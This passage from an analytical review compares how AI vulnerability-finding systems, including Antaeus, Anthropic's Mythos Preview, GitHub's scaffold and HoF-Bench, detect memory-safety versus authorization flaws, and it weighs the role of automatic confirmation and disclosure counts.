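The model then receives each selected function, along with the code of the functions it calls directly, the definitions it uses, and a summary of the repository written by another model. The summary describes what the software does, which kinds of users it distinguishes, what it protects, what information it outputs, and where outside requests enter. The model uses this material to list the function's sensitive operations and the conditions that would make each one safe, and to check whether the code meets those conditions. In libvirt, the sensitive operation is changing the waiting time, and the missing condition is that the caller must have write access.

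A final comparison removes complaints that apply throughout the repository. For each unmet condition, a program finds similar operations and calculates how many have the same complaint:

`coverage = similar operations with the same complaint / all similar operations`

Antaeus discards a report as a misunderstanding of the project's normal practice if there are enough similar operations and the coverage is high. This removed about a quarter of the false reports and none of the correct ones.

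The table counts a flaw as found if at least one of three runs identified both the right operation and the right missing condition. For false reports, it gives the average number per run.

| Method | Flaws found (of 35) | False reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.7, one function at a time | 9 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7 agent | 5 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7 agent with Antaeus's ranking | 13 | 1,060 |
| Opus 4.8 agent with Antaeus's ranking | 9 | 598 |
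| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 20 | 1,732 |
| Antaeus with GPT-5.4 | 14 | 3,606 |

Counting a flaw as found if a single run finds it understates Antaeus's lead, because the ordinary agents were less consistent across runs. With Opus 4.7, Antaeus found an average of 17.3 flaws per run, compared with 6.3 for the agent that used Antaeus's ranking.

The result for the Opus 4.7 agent without the ranking may be too low. In each of the 28 repositories with older flaws, at least one of the agent's three runs produced no false reports, so an entire run may have failed. Codex with GPT-5.4 found none of the 35 flaws, even with the ranking. This is surprising because the same model found 14 inside Antaeus.

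In tests of Antaeus, information about the application helped much more than a newer model did. Without the code and definitions around each function, Opus 4.7 found 13 flaws instead of 20. Without the summary of the repository, it found 11 and missed the libvirt flaw. Replacing Opus 4.7 with the newer Opus 4.8 left the total at 20. Armillotta and colleagues did not compare different amounts of reasoning.

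There is no sign that Antaeus depended on remembering published flaws. With Opus 4.7, it found 16 of the 28 older flaws and 4 of the 7 that became public after the models' training data ended, or 57 percent of each. Seven flaws are too few to rule out a substantial effect from remembering. The models may also have known the software itself, since Armillotta and colleagues left the names in place.

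Like any comparison with similar code, Antaeus's way of inferring rules can fail if developers forgot a check throughout an application. Antaeus could then treat the omission as normal practice and discard a correct report.

The remaining reports also take a lot of work to sort. With Opus 4.7, Antaeus produced about 87 false reports for each known flaw it found, though some of these may describe real flaws that nobody has confirmed. The model calls cost about $530 for all 35 repositories. At ten minutes per report, a reviewer would need almost 290 hours to check the false ones.

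## Which flaws frontier models find in real software, and the role of automatic confirmation

Since late 2025, companies have used models to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. For memory errors, a crash detector can do most of the sorting that Antaeus leaves to a reviewer, which may affect which flaws models find and which ones people publish.

### Memory errors in C, access control in web applications

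Anthropic published the best-known account of a frontier model finding flaws in real software in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations so they could secure their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers started Claude Code on a copy of a program, asked it in one paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read and run the code. They had each agent focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw.

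The flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail are mostly memory errors. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for this focus, roughly in order of priority:

- Operating systems, browsers and other critical software are written in languages that allow memory errors.
- People have audited this code so often that the remaining flaws are hard to find, which makes them a good test.
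- Memory errors are particularly easy to verify.
- The team has long experience with them.

None of the four reasons is that the model did worse on other flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that it also found many logic flaws. Anthropic lists some from web applications, including ways for a visitor to become an administrator or log in without a password. It does not say how many flaws of each class the model found, and it withheld details because developers had not yet fixed the flaws.

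Carlini and colleagues also write that the model reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does. Their example is a login function, which should admit only authorized users. Almost every application has that rule, so the example gives little evidence about whether the model can work out who is allowed to read a particular invoice.

Anthropic has since published the classes of some flaws. On 2 November 2026, its disclosure dashboard listed 95 public CVE records for flaws that its models had found (Anthropic, 2026).

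| Class | Records (of 95) |
|---|---:|
| Out-of-bounds access and use-after-free | 65 |
| Certificates, signatures and other cryptography | 9 |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 6 |
| Authentication and authorization | 5 |
| Other | 10 |

Most of these records concern programs written in C or C++, such as Wireshark and LibreOffice. Only 12 concern web applications and similar services, such as Rocket.Chat and Gitea. Of those, four describe authentication or authorization flaws and four describe injection flaws.

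GitHub Security Lab searched different software and found a different mix of flaws. *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a scaffold that the team ran on 40 repositories, mostly multi-user web applications, with models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The model first records each component's purpose, its entry points and what its users can normally do. It then suggests kinds of vulnerability that the component might have. A fresh session audits each suggestion and must describe a realistic attack before it reports a flaw.

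The model marked 139 suggestions as real vulnerabilities. Of these, 53 concerned access control or authentication, and none concerned memory. In WooCommerce, an online shop platform, signed-in customers could view the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who had ordered as guests. In Outline, a document-sharing tool for teams, a route for adding a group to a document required permission to edit the document but not to manage its users. An editor could therefore give administrator rights to a group they belonged to.

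AISLE, a company that sells an AI-based analyzer, searched both kinds of software for flaws. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) turned 95 of AISLE's published discoveries into a benchmark, *HoF-Bench*.

| Organisation | Software | Authentication and authorization flaws |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Mostly C and C++ programs | 5 of 95 (5%) |
| GitHub | Mostly multi-user web applications | 53 of 139 (38%) |
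| AISLE | Four C projects and four web applications | 37 of 95 (39%) |

These counts are not fully comparable, because GitHub's are the model's own verdicts and include duplicates. But one would expect a large difference between Anthropic's and GitHub's counts given the software each chose.

It is hard to infer a model's strengths from totals. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compared 186 flaws found with AI with all 40,323 CVEs in a 2026 baseline. Memory corruption made up at least half of the AI-discovered group but less than a fifth of the baseline, while injection made up about 4 percent of the AI-discovered group and more than 20 percent of the baseline. Verma sees a shift in the kinds of flaws AI uncovers, but the figures could be the same if people were mainly pointing models at C code. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the security firm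 VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 alone (CyberScoop, 2026).

### How many reports survive checking

GitHub concludes from its results that language models are particularly good at finding logic bugs. It divided its categories into two groups, and the table shows seven of the categories and the totals for both groups.

| Category | Suggested | Marked as real by the model | Rate |
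|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Business logic | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
| Authentication | 91 | 15 | 16.5% |
| Path traversal | 61 | 10 | 16.4% |
| IDOR and access control | 241 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 131 | 17 | 13.0% |
| Command injection | 39 | 5 | 12.8% |
| SQL injection | 9 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All logical issues | 439 | 72 | 16.4% |
| All technical issues | 501 | 60 | 12.0% |

The 25 percent rate for business logic comes from only 24 suggestions. If business logic's true rate were the same as for everything else, six or more of the 24 would still pass about one time in ten. IDOR produced the most findings mainly because the model suggested it so often, and its rate was almost the same as for path traversal. The difference between the two groups is borderline (p ≈ 0.05), and even that overstates the evidence, because GitHub ran each repository about twice and counted repeated findings separately.

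These rates also measure only how often the model accepted its own suggestions. After removing duplicates, GitHub's researchers checked the 91 findings left by hand. They rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, and kept 19. They do not break these figures down by vulnerability class, so the share of correct IDOR reports is unknown. Some reports were false because the model missed one of several layers of authentication, much as Claude Code missed scattered checks in Semgrep's test.

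The scaffold may also have favoured logic flaws. It had the model record what users can normally do, which supplies part of the policy, and assess whether a component had complex access-control logic. GitHub's results are good evidence that models can find serious authorization flaws in deployed software, but weak evidence that they find them more reliably than injection flaws.

Even for memory errors, a confirmed bug may not be a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from invented ones, and that all 112 bugs Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox were real. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that only 22 of those 112 reports led to accepted vulnerabilities. A detector can prove that a memory error occurred without showing that an attacker could gain anything from it.

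Developers also disagree with models about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity also notes that the developers of curl, a program for transferring data, judged three of five findings from Mythos to be false, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability.

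### The argument from automatic confirmation

There is a plausible argument that models should improve at memory errors and other easily checked flaws before they improve at authorization and business logic:

1. A memory error can trigger a detector, while an unauthorized read returns a normal response.
2. A detector makes searching cheaper, because a team can run a model many times and discard reports that fail the check.
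3. A detector can also improve training, because developers can reward a model automatically for each flaw it demonstrates.
4. Progress should therefore come first on flaws that a program can confirm.

Automatic confirmation could greatly reduce the time people spend reading reports. Suppose a model correctly reports a certain flaw in 2 percent of its attempts and files a false report in all the others. In 200 attempts, the chance of at least one correct report is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. With a perfect detector, someone would read only about four reports. Without one, a person who spends ten minutes on each report would need about 33 hours to read all 200. Heelan faced this problem when he found o3's report of the ksmbd flaw among many wrong ones.

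Pesoli and colleagues write that an engineer can support a whole class of memory errors with one detector, but a logic flaw depends on facts about the application, such as who may trigger a certain change. Carlini and colleagues also say that logic flaws are harder to search for automatically than memory errors, and that they could not validate them nearly as well.

### Which parts researchers have measured

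The claim that detectors confirm memory errors is well supported. In addition to the Firefox result, Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives among several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg. The other half of the claim, that an unauthorized response looks normal, follows from how such flaws work. Yang and colleagues needed hidden checks for AnonVul because such responses look normal.

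However, flaws that are easy to recognise are not always easy to confirm, and vice versa. SQL injection causes no memory error, so it needs a different test, such as checking whether an injected command makes the database pause, which can work on many applications. Some authentication flaws have a general test too. GitHub's scaffold found that the login code in one configuration of the chat software Rocket.Chat did not wait for the result of the password check. The code received a placeholder instead, which JavaScript treats as true, so any password worked. A program can test for this flaw in any application by trying to log in with a wrong password. The argument therefore applies much better to ownership rules and workflows than to authentication.

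The idea that a detector helps a model find flaws is partly an inference. Carlini and colleagues report high precision with a detector, but they do not run the same model without one to see how many fewer flaws it would find.

HoF-Bench gives indirect evidence because its scaffold reads code without running it. Simecek and colleagues tested ten small or inexpensive models, giving each four attempts per flaw and using medium reasoning effort where the model supported it. The models received the files containing the flaw but no description of it. A stronger model then judged whether any report described that flaw. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws.

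| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Models (of 10) that found each authentication or authorization flaw, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 8.1 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 5.8 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 3.0 |

The memory errors in this benchmark are concentrated in C, the language where the models did worst. This is consistent with the idea that success on memory errors elsewhere depends heavily on running the code. But the C projects are large and heavily audited, and authorization and authentication flaws were harder in C too. Programming language explained more than twice as much of the variation in results as the class of flaw did.

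The results also suggest that small models can recognise many authorization flaws in web applications when given the right file. This agrees with ABSENTIA's results, where directing the model to each route produced most of the gain. In half the runs, Simecek and colleagues also gave the models a short briefing on the component's purpose and trust boundaries. This raised the success rate only from 52 to 54 percent, a much smaller gain than Antaeus got from its repository summary. The briefing may have helped less because the models in HoF-Bench already had the complete files.

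HoF-Bench cannot measure how hard each class of flaw is to find in general, because AISLE's own analyzer found every flaw in it. Any kind of flaw that language models usually miss would be absent from the benchmark. Pesoli and colleagues similarly object to tests that repeat known discoveries, because finding a flaw is much easier after someone has pointed to the right part of the code than in an open search.

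It is also an inference that automatic confirmation benefits training. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and attribute its ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, may still have contributed to those improvements. But practice at following and repairing code could help with a misplaced ownership check as much as with a memory error. Testing the claim would require training one model with rewards for confirmed crashes and another without them, and comparing them on each kind of flaw.

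Researchers have measured the predicted progress only for flaws that cause crashes. Anthropic runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program).

| Model | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 150 to 175 at level 1, about 100 at level 2 | 1 | 0 |
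| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

This is a large improvement in finding crashes, but Anthropic published no similar series for logic flaws. The comparison is also between two different models, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In Semgrep's test, Mythos found only 14 percent of the known IDORs, but that test included no memory errors for comparison. The claim that models improved first at finding crashing flaws therefore remains untested.

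### Oracles for authorization

One reply to the argument is that authorization flaws have an oracle too, since a program can replay one user's request from another user's account. In the invoicing application, it might get these results:

| Caller | Response to a request for invoice 1041 |
|---|---|
| The owner | The invoice |
| Another customer | The same invoice |
| A visitor who has not logged in | Refused |

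This pattern suggests an IDOR, and a program can look for it on every route that reads data. On routes that change data, the program must also check whether the change took effect. The visitor's request helps to rule out public data.

Replaying a request can confirm that another customer obtained access, but not that the application should have refused it, since that customer could be the owner's accountant. According to the entry on missing authorization in GCVE's public copy of the *Common Weakness Enumeration*, automated testing may find every interface that lacks authorization, but a person has to decide whether the missing authorization violates the business logic.

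People also have to judge what AddressSanitizer finds, as shown by the 90 Firefox reports that did not count as vulnerabilities. But a memory error is a real mistake, so they only have to decide how much it matters, whereas with a replayed request they first have to decide whether there is a mistake.

A team can settle that question in advance by writing down its policy. For an application with 220 routes and four roles, a table of which roles may use which routes gives a program 880 cases to test before every release. A single rule, such as "no customer may read another customer's invoices", can cover many routes at once. AnonVul shows that such checks can work on real software, although Yang and colleagues wrote theirs for flaws they already knew about.

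The drawback is that each application needs its own policy. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that when a scaffold is engineered for a known class of flaw, part of the ability comes from the scaffold rather than the model. That matters for comparing models but hardly matters to a team protecting its own application. Once the checks exist, the team can run a model hundreds of times and keep only the confirmed reports, as it would with memory errors. If the argument from automatic confirmation is right, progress on authorization flaws should therefore be delayed rather than permanently limited, and better checks could shorten the delay.

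### Why counts of discoveries are not recall

The other main reply is that published discoveries reflect where people looked. The number of published flaws in a class depends on several things besides the model's ability:

`published = flaws present × share searched × share found × share confirmed and disclosed`

Suppose two classes each have 200 flaws, and a model finds 30 percent of the flaws in any code it searches.

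| Stage | Memory errors | Authorization flaws |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws present | 200 | 200 |
| In code that the team searched | 160 | 40 |
| Found by the model (30%) | 48 | 12 |
| Confirmed and disclosed | 48 | 6 |

The team publishes eight times as many memory errors as logic and authorization flaws, although the model is equally good at finding both. The team's choice of code accounts for a factor of four, and automatic confirmation for a factor of two. If the team searched mostly web applications, it could publish more logic and authorization flaws than memory errors.

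Calculating recall would require the first row of that table, which nobody knows for real software. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, needs no list of known flaws because it asks agents to construct an input that makes a program reach a chosen line. But reaching a line does not show whether a user should have been allowed to reach it.

Most of the evidence is not public. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and the company had reported 5,087 to maintainers. The 95 public CVE records that give a vulnerability class amount to about one for every 400 candidates. Developers usually get 90 days before an unpatched flaw becomes public, so disclosures lag behind what the models can do, as Anthropic notes. The totals can also change, and Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that some of its November totals fell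 because many earlier reports were duplicates and it had withdrawn others.

Pesoli and colleagues recommend that companies publish the number of raw candidates, distinct reports and accepted findings, along with the number of runs and the cost of those that failed. Anthropic already publishes some of this. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of its candidates and confirmed 94.2 percent, including real bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. Breaking that rate down by vulnerability class would show whether authorization reports fail review more often than reports of memory errors.
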